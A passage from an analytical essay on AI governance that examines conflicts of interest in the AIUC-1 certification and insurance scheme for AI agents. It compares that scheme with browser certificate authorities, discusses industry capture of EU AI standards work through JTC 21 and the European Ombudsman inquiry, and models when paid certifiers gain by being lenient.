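The consortium gives outsiders some influence over the text. In February 2026, Schellman reported that it had more than 60 security leaders, and Sensiba later reported more than 250. The Cloud Security Alliance says contributors come from institutions including Stanford, MIT, MITRE, Google Cloud and Cisco. Many consortium members work for large companies that buy AI agents, so they have a reason to want demanding requirements. But they don't issue the certificates, and AIUC still publishes the standard.

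The most troubling overlap is in the preparation for the audit. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (April 2026) describes a process of four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the client's policies and technical safeguards, then works with the client to fix them and "develop the missing pieces". After that, AIUC tests the agent, and an auditor carries out the full audit. AIUC thus helps to build some of the safeguards it later tests. A certifier that gave an ISO/IEC 42001 client such help would break the ban on advice in ISO/IEC 42006.

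Schellman stresses that it acts only as an independent assessor and doesn't advise, but its February announcement listed "certification guidance" among its tasks. Sensiba offers to help clients "assess, strengthen, and certify" their agents and says identified gaps are addressed before the technical testing. These phrases may only mean telling a client what is missing, as any auditor does. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows that but doesn't allow auditors to propose the solution. A buyer could ask the auditor whether it, or AIUC, wrote any of the policies or safeguards in the report.

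AIUC recommended a stricter separation to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026. For high-risk uses of AI in banks, it argued that a function separate from development and operation should challenge the design of the controls and the test plan. It also wanted the bank, not the assessor or the tool's provider, to decide whether a deployment was acceptable. The first principle should arguably also apply to a certifier that helps develop a safeguard.

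AIUC also has a good deal of discretion over the tests. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, reported 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. KPMG (2026) reported more than 900 for its platform. The products differ, so the smaller number could be adequate. But AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate, and neither company's announcement mentions an outside judgement on how many tests were enough.

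According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, an AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and the holder must undergo technical tests at least every three months to keep it. Mindgard found no public procedure for fixing a failed retest or for a grace period. It is strange to leave this unpublished, because a certifier's interests conflict most directly with a buyer's when a certificate may have to be withdrawn. AIUC could set a deadline for repairs and publish a notice whenever it suspends a certificate, without giving any of its roles to another company.

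### The AICPA joins in October 2026

The AICPA and AIUC announced their joint certification on 19 October 2026 and called it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, Bramwell reported. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a widely used kind of report on how a company controls and protects its information systems, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

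SOC 2 divides the jobs differently from AIUC-1. The AICPA writes the criteria, and licensed accountants from independent firms assess companies against them. Ten days after the joint announcement, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reported that the AICPA had opened a public consultation on changes to those criteria. Outsiders can therefore comment on the SOC 2 half of the combined product before it changes.

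The partnership could make the audit part more trustworthy. According to the Journal of Accountancy, accountants have professional duties of independence and objectivity, overseen by a licensing system. An accountant who signs a misleading report could lose the right to practise, a heavier penalty than losing one client. But the AICPA represents the profession that sells these reports, so it has an interest in a growing market for them.

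An accountant's duties don't bind AIUC when it writes the requirements, tests the agent or arranges an insurance policy. If AIUC keeps those jobs in the joint offering, adding a licensed accountant improves the check on documents and operating practices but does little for the independence of the technical tests, which distinguish AIUC-1 from older certificates.

### Does an insurer pay for its own mistakes?

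AIUC writes the framework, runs the technical evaluations, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser's main criticism is that one company holds all these roles. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Zack Korman, a security researcher whom Zeltser cites, sees a conflict of interest at every step.

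AIUC partly invites the comparison with ratings. A digest of an interview with its chief executive, Rune Kvist (TBPN's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs*, 2026), describes the standard as modelled on SOC 2 and on Moody's ratings. Moody's was one of the agencies whose ratings of mortgage securities failed in 2008.

AIUC's founders argue that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. A rating agency in 2007 could collect its fee and leave investors with the loss, whereas an insurer that misjudges an agent has to pay claims. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, cites Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia as an early precedent, crediting it with rewarding safer building and punishing recklessness. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, and Trout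 was consulting for it.

American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that these ratings are reliable because the insurers have money at stake and demand accuracy. The example only partly applies to AIUC-1, because the company seeking the certificate pays for the assessment, whereas car insurers pay for both the ratings and the claims.

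AIUC also has less money at risk than an insurer would, because it is a managing general agent. It designs, prices and sells the policies, but Beazley's money backs them, according to Mindgard. AIUC earns a commission on premiums and may earn more if the policies produce few losses.

Suppose, as an invented example, that AIUC sells 50 policies at $100,000 each and receives 15% of the $5 million in premiums, plus a tenth of any profit the insurer makes on them. AIUC earns $750,000 from the premiums regardless of claims. If one certified agent causes a $2 million claim, the insurer pays it, and AIUC directly loses at most $200,000 of its profit share, a tenth of the claim. The real terms could be better or worse.

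AIUC could still suffer indirectly, perhaps severely. If claims mount, Beazley can raise prices or stop backing the policies, and AIUC can't sell cover without an insurer behind it. Beazley therefore has good reason to examine AIUC's tests, and in that sense it is a useful outside check. But Beazley needs tests that are good enough for pricing, which doesn't necessarily require a strict public certificate. If an agent barely passes, an insurer can charge more, lower the maximum payout or exclude the worst risks, and the agent will still carry the same certificate as a much safer one.

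The insurer can also contest a claim. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, lists refusing to pay among the tools insurers use to control their risks. That may encourage policyholders to be careful, but it also means a harmful failure by a certified agent won't always cost the insurer money.

Some certificates also have no AIUC policy attached, because companies don't have to buy the insurance after certification. If an agent without AIUC insurance fails, AIUC will be embarrassed and perhaps sued, but it will have no policy claim to pay. An unrelated insurer may have to pay instead. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports on an AIUC study which found that losses from agents could fall under existing policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, including those for cyber risks, company directors and general liability. The finding is a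 good argument for dedicated AI insurance, but it weakens the claim that AIUC will pay when its certificates are wrong.

AIUC can sell certificates now, but the evidence from claims may take years to build up. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the insurance adviser Joerg Proeve calls AI liability claims sparse and the total premium for dedicated cover immaterial. Proeve had seen no public demonstration that AI test scores predict the frequency or size of losses, and adds that an evaluator's data are no longer independent when it is also the insurer.

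Cyber insurance had a similar problem. For years, Proeve recalls, applicants ticked a box saying they used multi-factor authentication, and half the time they hadn't deployed it properly. Insurers began to verify the answers only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021 caused large losses. For some AI failures, nobody would want to wait for such losses before checking.

The kind of harm matters most. The founders' argument is fairly persuasive for harms that an insurer can count and, with enough claims, learn to price. The ElevenLabs policy covers harms of this kind, namely financial losses from hallucinations (false statements by the AI) and data leaks, according to TBPN. If a customer loses money by relying on a wrong answer about a refund, there is a victim, an amount and a likely claim within months.

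The threat of claims has much less effect for rare and very large harms, including those from cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, which AIUC-1 also covers. An insurer's liability stops at the policy's limit, so a disaster a hundred times larger than the limit costs it the same as one that just reaches it, and the victims or the public bear the rest. AIUC-1's requirements in these areas also leave more room for paperwork. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* summarises them as "implement or document guardrails", and Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society sections.

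Insurance probably gives AIUC some reason to be careful about common, insured losses, but I would not assume that this applies to every certificate or every requirement in the standard.

### How web certificates divide the work

Web browsers rely on a scheme with more separation. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority issues the certificate. In this scheme, the authority is itself under assessment, because browsers have to decide which authorities to trust. A bad authority is dangerous to everyone because it could issue a certificate for almost any site, including the bank's.

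Three groups divide the main jobs:

- The CA/Browser Forum, whose voting members are certificate authorities and browser makers, writes the common rules. A proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast by authorities and more than half of those cast by browser makers.
- Outside auditors check each authority, normally every year. The authority chooses and pays its auditor.
- Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft each decide which authorities their software trusts. They can add requirements of their own and remove an authority without the Forum's consent.

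So the auditor depends on its client for fees, as in most certification. But the browser maker does not lose a fee if it rejects the audit result, and it can enforce its decision through a software update that warns users when they visit an affected site.

Browser makers have used this power against small and large authorities. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that had passed its audits, created more than 500 fraudulent certificates, and someone used one of them to intercept Google traffic from people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. In 2017 Google and Mozilla decided to phase out trust in certificates from Symantec, one of the largest authorities in the world, after it had failed to supervise partners that issued certificates in its name. Symantec sold its certificate business. In 2024 Google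 announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust after repeated compliance failures.

Browser makers can also discipline auditors. When Mozilla acted against the Chinese certificate authority WoSign in 2016 for backdating certificates, it also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office. An auditor that misses serious problems therefore risks losing access to the market.

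Public records made much of this possible. Since 2018 Chrome has required newly issued certificates to appear in public logs, where researchers can look for errors. An authority can't keep an embarrassing certificate out of the logs without making it useless in Chrome. The logs are therefore a much stronger check than a register where companies choose which successes to list.

The separation has drawbacks. When browsers remove an authority, its customers have to replace their certificates even if they did nothing wrong. Google took more than a year to remove Symantec because it had so many customers, and in the meantime users kept relying on an authority that Google no longer considered trustworthy. Smaller authorities also have to pay for audits and follow several browser makers' rules in addition to the Forum's.

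Power has also shifted to a few technology companies. In 2019 certificate authorities voted down a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate to about 13 months. Apple imposed the limit in its own software the next year, and Google and Mozilla followed. The shorter limit may well have improved security, but it took effect despite the authorities' vote. An authority that disagrees with its removal cannot appeal to an independent tribunal within the scheme. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it helps decide whether its competitors are removed.

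AI certification has no obvious equivalent of the browser. A company that buys an agent usually reads the certificate once, during procurement, and the agent keeps working if the certifier later withdraws the certificate. Cloud platforms or app marketplaces could come closest by blocking agents that lack a valid certificate, but some of them also sell agents and would face the same suspicion as Google. Public logs would be easier to copy. AIUC could publish each certificate with its exact scope, test dates, failed retests and any withdrawal. Outsiders could then start to check AIUC's record, even while it keeps its other roles.

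## How can companies capture the writing of a standard?

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them, and that it mostly works for their benefit. Many earlier economists had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public and sometimes do it badly. Stigler treated regulation as something an industry can obtain in exchange for votes and money. Industries want it because the state can keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or support prices.

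Companies can capture the writing of a standard because each has more at stake in a given rule than any one member of the public does. Suppose that each year a testing requirement would cost one AI developer $5 million and spare ten million users $1 of harm each. Together, the users would gain twice what the developer would lose. But no user will spend an afternoon reading a draft standard to save a dollar, while the developer can profitably pay several engineers to oppose the requirement.

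In one test of his theory, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and tighter where trucks competed with railways for short journeys. The pattern fits the theory, but the correlation doesn't show what the farmers or the railways did.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Someone who alleges capture should do three things:

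- give a defensible account of the public interest in the matter;
- show that the rule moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry meant this to happen and acted in a way that plausibly caused it.

Heavy industry attendance doesn't meet this test. If 80 of the 100 people on a committee work for AI developers, they have an opportunity to weaken the standard, but they may not have taken it. They might have written strict requirements because they feared that a careless competitor's accident would damage them all, or they might have spent two years disagreeing. A committee with only a few company employees could still be captured if those few wrote the text. Detecting capture requires comparing drafts and finding out who asked for which change.

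Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the rule still does some good but less than it should. Capture can make a rule too strict as well as too lax. Stigler worried mostly about rules that keep newcomers out. An AI standard could do that by requiring paperwork that large developers already produce and small ones can't afford, or it could require so little that every developer passes.

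### Ways to steer a draft

Taking part is expensive and slow, even if nobody tries to exploit this. Participants normally pay a fee to a national standards body, cover their own travel and spend months learning the procedure. Guido De Jongh, an adviser to the trade union confederation ETUC, called the fees a barrier for non-commercial bodies, according to *Expert hearing* from the EESC, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that one participant from a non-profit needed nine months just to get access to the documents. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and it interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards for the investigation.

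The high cost of taking part favours large companies, but it isn't capture by itself, because companies may not have caused it. They come closer to capture when they use their money to increase their representation. A multinational with offices in several EU countries can join the standards body in each, and its employees can then attend the European committee as members of several national delegations.

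Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage, since everyone else must argue for each change. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a group often starts with an empty page and an open call for text. A company with an internal AI policy can send it in, while a charity would have to write a text from scratch. If the group adopts the company's policy, the company already complies with the standard.

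Borrowing an international text has a similar effect. JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, published a progress chart in late 2024. More than a third of the standards under way closely resembled ISO and IEC documents. The chart lists an editor for seven of those international documents, and six of the seven editors worked for companies.

Chairs have power too, because they often decide whether a group has reached agreement. When Corporate Europe Observatory checked, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired the ISO and IEC committee on AI, and employees of Fujitsu, NVIDIA and other companies led several of its working groups. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21. The head of a delegation must present the position its national committee agreed on, rather than an employer's preference. But one expert described subtler methods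 of influence, such as abstaining in a way that prompts everyone else to object.

JTC 21 doesn't entirely fit the pattern. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. This limits what the largest companies can do, but it is less of a check on business as a whole, because many small firms will have to meet the same requirements.

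Companies can also narrow the scope of a standard to exclude a problem, without anyone having to argue that the problem is unimportant. The definition of risk is one example. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explains that ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as a matter for the organisation, whereas the AI Act means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a lender's AI system wrongly turned down applicants from one district but saved the lender money, an organisation managing risks to its own objectives might weigh the savings against the harm and accept the result. Under the Act, the savings would not offset the harm to the applicants. Organisations following ISO/IEC 42001 are still expected to consider effects on individuals, but the standard sets no limit on those effects.

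In a related method, companies push for a standard that requires a process where the public needs a result. A standard for recruitment software could set a maximum difference between the error rates for men and women, or it could require the developer to look for bias, record what it finds and consider a remedy. A developer could follow every step of the second version and still sell a biased product. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, acknowledged that standards bodies tend to focus on process and that this makes it harder to enforce an outcome. However, drafters sometimes have good reasons to choose process rules. Researchers may not know what error rate is achievable, or the right limit may differ between a hospital and a shop. A process rule is better evidence of capture if the committee considered a workable threshold and dropped it after companies objected.

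Finally, a company that prefers the current rules can gain from delay.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 involved several of these methods. According to an expert who sat on both the international and the European committee, American interests and large technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality-management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international text also became editor of the European work on the subject. Other experts objected that the Act regulates products, while ISO/IEC 42001 covers organisations. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The argument delayed the work by more than a year.

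The first part of Carpenter and Moss's test is fairly easy to apply here, because the Act states what the public is supposed to get. There is also testimony that companies tried to move the rule in their direction. But the attempt failed on the main point. The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this purpose, and JTC 21 drafted its own standard, prEN 18286.

The push for ISO/IEC 42001 might still have succeeded in delaying the European work. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies slowed that work on purpose, to keep decisions at the international level. They may be right, but an honest disagreement between two stubborn groups would have taken just as long. The experts who refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 also prolonged the argument, and they seem to have had the better case. Internal company messages could settle whether the delay was deliberate,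 but nobody has published any.

### Packing a vote: Allied Tube v. Indian Head

The clearest case of packing concerned plastic tubing. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private US body, publishes the National Electrical Code. States and cities routinely turn the code into law, and many insurers, inspectors and builders rely on it, so a product that the code doesn't allow is very hard to sell.

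In the late 1970s the code approved steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires inside buildings. Indian Head made conduit from PVC, a plastic, which bent more easily and cost less to install. The company proposed that the 1981 edition allow it, and one of the NFPA's expert panels agreed. The proposal then needed a simple majority of the members present at the association's 1980 annual meeting.

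Allied Tube & Conduit was the largest American producer of steel conduit. It met with other steel companies and sales agents, and they agreed to fill the standards meeting with new members who would vote against plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people. Allied signed up 155 of them, including employees from two divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on the effort.

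At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and how to vote. Few of the recruits had the technical documents needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke. The meeting rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390, so it would have passed if five of the recruits had stayed at home.

Indian Head appealed to the NFPA's board, which rejected the appeal. The board concluded that the steel companies had got around the association's rules but had not broken any.

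Indian Head then sued under American competition law. Allied relied on the principle that companies may lobby the government together, even to harm a competitor. It argued that its campaign was a form of lobbying because governments adopted the code as law. A jury found Allied liable and put Indian Head's losses at $3.8 million, which the law triples. The trial judge overturned the verdict, an appeals court restored it, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld the appeals court by seven votes to two.

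The Court's majority held that the NFPA was not a legislature. Its members answered to no voters, and many had a commercial reason to keep a competitor's product out. A company with such an interest loses the protection for lobbying when it uses its own votes inside a private association to decide what the market may sell. The damages covered only what the code itself did to Indian Head's sales, without counting its adoption into law. (In the Hydrolevel case of 1982, the Court had already held a standards body liable for the conduct of its own volunteers.)

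The third part of the capture test is easy to establish because Allied's actions and their effect are clear. The first part, a departure from the public interest, is harder. PVC can give off toxic fumes when it burns, and the jury found that Allied genuinely believed, at least in part, that plastic conduit was unsafe. No court decided whether it was. The best evidence of a departure is that an expert panel had reviewed and approved the proposal, while the people who defeated it had not reviewed it at all. So even here, the argument rests more on how the members decided than on whether their decision was wrong.

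Recruiting large numbers of new members to vote would not work directly at ISO or CEN, where countries vote. A company would have to influence national committees instead, and that may take far fewer people. An officer of one such committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the text. At a European meeting, another expert heard people from seven countries make very similar points, which looked like consensus, but then realised that "they all have the same line manager".

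### Who writes Europe's AI standards?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else was in the room. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added people whom others had described as members, and a few from conference pages and similar sources. This produced 143 names:

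| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up the 55% that the press reported. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, came from American firms, which is roughly as many as civil society had. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list. Euronews (2025) reported at least three members from Google, but two of them had recently left the company.

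The list is incomplete. The Commission, which can see the register, put the membership at more than 200. If it was exactly 200 and none of the 57 missing people worked for a company or consultancy, the business share would be 39%. If all of them did, it would be 68%. Consultants may be overrepresented on the list, because they look for clients on LinkedIn and have more reason than most to advertise their membership, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online. The group also could not confirm that everyone who claimed to be a member was one.

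In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry still supplied most of the participants and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. But a year later it told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, citing a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group had sent out in March 2025.

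The two counts may differ less than they seem to, because much depends on how consultants are classified. If Corporate Europe Observatory had classed its 24 consultants as independent experts, companies would have had 38% of the places and everyone else 62%. Some consultants do work for themselves, but others may represent a client, whom they don't have to name. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that only participants can open, so outsiders can't check how many people answered or how the questionnaire defined "independent".

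The national committees, which decide how countries vote, seem less balanced. On the French AI committee, industry held more than half of the places and civil society held 4%. On the British committee, two of 89 members came from civil society. On the Dutch committee, 30 of 52 members came from industry.

These counts can't show who did the work, because a member who attends twice a year counts the same as one who drafts every week. They also don't show what anyone argued for, or whether a requirement became weaker as a result. The interviews help fill this gap. Several people, including Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, independently described companies speaking through more than one delegation. But a campaign group chose the interviewees, several of the sharpest remarks are anonymous, and the account includes no reply from Microsoft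 or the other companies. Some participants from civil society also said they were making a real difference in the working groups.

The figures are good evidence that large companies had the opportunity to shape the standards, but they do not establish that the companies captured them.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, so the complaint was about the Commission's supervision of them. The group wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

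Its model was the rulebook for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise on new laws. After an earlier inquiry into those groups, the European Ombudsman reported that their minutes had to be "meaningful and complete", that members could have dissenting opinions published, and that registration in the EU's lobby register had become mandatory.

The complaint also drew on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that the Commission must monitor the writing of harmonised standards in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that these standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in reading them. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025 with 13 questions, which she set out in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.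 She found it hard to reconcile the case law with the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how.

The European Commission answered in February 2026 that it did a good deal of monitoring. Seven officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. In February 2025, about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. Commission staff would assess the finished standards against a checklist that calls for reproducible tests and requirements clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. The Commission had used the consultancy EY, which has people on JTC 21, to assess earlier standards, but had ruled it out for these. The European Parliament and member states could still object after publication.

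The Commission refused to go as far as Corporate Europe Observatory wanted on openness:

- A draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard in the Official Journal, so the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas.
- Publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.
- The rules for expert groups require members to have no conflict of interest. Applied to JTC 21, they would exclude AI providers and the expertise they bring.

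The last argument is persuasive against banning conflicts of interest, but it does not justify keeping them secret. A committee could let a Microsoft engineer take part and also publish the engineer's employer. The commercial argument has some force for drafts, because a free draft might replace a sale, but a public list of members' employers seems unlikely to reduce sales. The Commission could not have published such a list at once, since the committee's platform records only which national body appointed each expert.

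In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman thanked the Commission for explaining its monitoring but wrote that important issues remained about transparency. The Court had not decided whether the public might also have an overriding interest in minutes and lists of participants. The Ombudsman asked for a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness.

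The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and made several suggestions. Her office announced the result two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, which makes the decision sound worse for the Commission than it was.

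The decision is about how well the Commission supervised the process, not whether companies weakened any requirement. The inquiry could hardly have determined that, because there was no approved text to compare with the law. When the Commission replied in February, it had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act.

### Should the Commission write contested standards itself?

Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, think better supervision is not enough for some subjects. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes their proposal for two tracks. CEN, CENELEC and their telecoms counterpart ETSI would keep writing standards that make products work together or provide minimum protection for health and safety. The Commission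 would preside over the drafting where the interests of a product's provider conflict with other people's, or where protecting those people is politically contentious. It would do this through common specifications, technical rules that the Commission adopts itself.

Their argument starts from the kind of decision involved. Engineers can test whether a plug fits a socket, and nearly everyone wants it to fit. But no experiment can settle how much bias to tolerate in a system that screens job applicants, and the applicants and the software company want different answers. Christine Galvagna of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had raised a similar concern while the AI Act was still a draft. Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance* that standards bodies seemed to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

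Industry has expertise that the Commission lacks, which is a good reason to include its engineers in writing a standard. The Commission's officials don't train models or run them in hospitals, and a rule that nobody can test would protect no one. But the engineers' expertise doesn't mean they should also decide how much risk other people must accept. The Commission could ask companies for evidence about what is feasible and then set the limit itself.

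Companies can influence a standard even though national bodies hold the formal votes, because each national body takes its position from a committee at home. If the British and French figures are typical, consumers and workers have hardly any voice on those committees. The four European organisations that the EU funds to represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests have no vote.

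The most serious objection is that public authorities can be captured too. Stigler's theory was about government regulators. Corporate Europe Observatory itself complains that industry lobbied heavily over the AI Act, and that the Commission's process for a code of practice on general-purpose AI gave model developers special workshops with the people in charge. If the group is right about the code, having the Commission write the standards would not have kept companies out of the drafting.

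Birhane and colleagues (2026) list many capture mechanisms that AI companies use outside standards committees, including attempts to shape how people talk about regulation. An idea such as "regulation kills innovation" can affect a Commission official as easily as a committee chair. Their evidence comes from news reports, which cover lawsuits, leaks and quarrels but rarely working group discussions, so the number of stories about a mechanism is weak evidence of how common it is. Many reports also describe what a company tried to do without establishing that the policy changed because of it. The list is useful for deciding where to look, but each case would still have to pass Carpenter and Moss's test.

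The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications for AI and would reconsider only if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate. Companies are not the only ones with doubts about common specifications. KAN, a German body that represents workplace-safety interests in standardisation, published a critical assessment of them in October 2024, according to its *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*.

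Yeung and Shaw have the better argument about how much harm is acceptable to people who take no part in writing the standard. These are political choices, and voters can at least punish a government for them. Their proposal is weaker at preventing influence, because lobbyists would follow the decision to Brussels. But they would be lobbying an institution that must answer requests for documents and whose decisions people can challenge in court.

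### What would make capture harder?

The most direct remedy is to cap each category of interest. One model is the American rule that no category should normally hold more than a third of the votes on a safety standard. Applying that limit to seats on JTC 21 would be drastic. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 78 members from companies and consultancies and 65 from elsewhere. To keep business at a third, 46 of the 78 would have to leave, taking much of the practical knowledge with them, and only 32 would remain. It would be better to cap votes and let everyone speak.

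A cap on votes at European level would achieve little unless it also applied to the national committees, where companies can influence how a country votes. Someone would also have to decide who counts as a consultant, because a company that has reached its limit could hire an "independent" expert, as interviewees suspect some already do in countries where they have no office. Given the case of the seven people with one line manager, a simpler rule would be to count everyone the same corporate group employs or pays as one participant, whatever country they come from.

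Funding civil-society seats deals with the cost of attendance, and the EU already does this to some extent. According to the European Commission, average annual grants for representation are €1.65 million for small firms, €1.37 million for consumers, €833,000 for environmental groups and €366,000 for trade unions. These sums cover every subject from toys to lifts. If a full-time expert costs €120,000 a year, which is only a guess, the unions' grant would pay for three. The EESC's *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* calls for adequate funding and simpler access, and ECOS's *EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025) calls for a stronger legal duty to include civil society. ECOS receives one of the grants, so it has an interest in the matter, but others report similar barriers to the ones it describes.

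Money alone won't give the EU-funded groups influence if the important texts come from ISO and IEC. BEUC's Dornier pointed out that these groups have no automatic right to attend there, and that attending would take twice the resources.

Publishing member lists and minutes costs much less. The usual worry is that people will speak less frankly and settle matters in private beforehand. Some already settle matters this way. Shrishak thought the best tactic for a large company was to win the argument in Germany and France before the issue "comes to the table". Minutes would not record those earlier discussions. But a list of members' employers and clients would let anyone see that the same company pays five delegations, and publishing it would not make people speak less frankly.

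Publishing each comment on a draft, with the name of the organisation that made it and the committee's reason for accepting or rejecting it, is the remedy that would help most in proving or disproving capture. If a numerical limit appeared in one draft and was missing from a later one, a reader could see who asked for the change. The second and third parts of the capture test require this evidence. It would also show when companies had taken part in large numbers without capturing the standard.

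EU law already imposes a limited duty to answer comments on draft standards, and CEN reports on how it applies this duty. The duty covers only comments from standards bodies and the Commission, so it doesn't entitle a patients' group that found a fault in a draft to an answer. Committees must record their response to every comment at the enquiry stage anyway, so publishing the responses would take little extra work, although some national bodies would no doubt object.

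In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new regulation on standards to replace the 2012 one. It would strengthen the duty to give small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities an effective part in developing standards, and add requirements on transparency and accountability, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). It would also provide free access to standards developed under EU law. Adach (2026), writing for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, welcomed the plan in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* and expected open-source groups to benefit. On 3 December, three small-business groups supported the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation of their members, in Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*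 (2026).

The proposal also aims to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. That would make delay a less useful tactic, but it would also give small organisations less time to read a draft and find the clause that matters. The 2025 shortcut for the late AI standards had the same drawback. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal's text, and the companies that write standards will lobby them too.

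## Do certifiers stay honest when the companies they assess pay them?

A company that can't weaken a standard can still look for a certifier that applies it loosely. A certifier can lose the client's fees if it refuses a certificate. It can lose far more by issuing an undeserved one, but that loss depends on somebody finding out.

### When leniency pays

Suppose a certifier finds that an AI developer falls short of a requirement. The developer is worth $500,000 in future fees, and there is a 60% chance that it will go elsewhere if the certifier refuses. On average, then, refusing costs $300,000. If the certifier overlooks the problem and the public learns of it, the certifier loses $5 million in other clients, damages and perhaps its accreditation. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the chance of exposure:

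| Chance of exposure | Expected cost of leniency | Expected cost of refusal | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100,000 | $300,000 | Leniency |
| 6% | $300,000 | $300,000 | Neither |
| 10% | $500,000 | $300,000 | Refusal |

In general, leniency pays when

*chance that a refused client leaves × future fees > chance of exposure × cost of exposure.*

A remedy has to change at least one of these four quantities. If someone other than the client chooses the certifier, the client can't switch to a more lenient one. Repeat inspections raise the chance of exposure, and legal liability increases what the certifier loses if exposed. New certifiers with few other clients may be a particular concern. Such a firm might lose only $1 million if a scandal broke, and leniency would then be profitable until the chance of exposure reached 30%.

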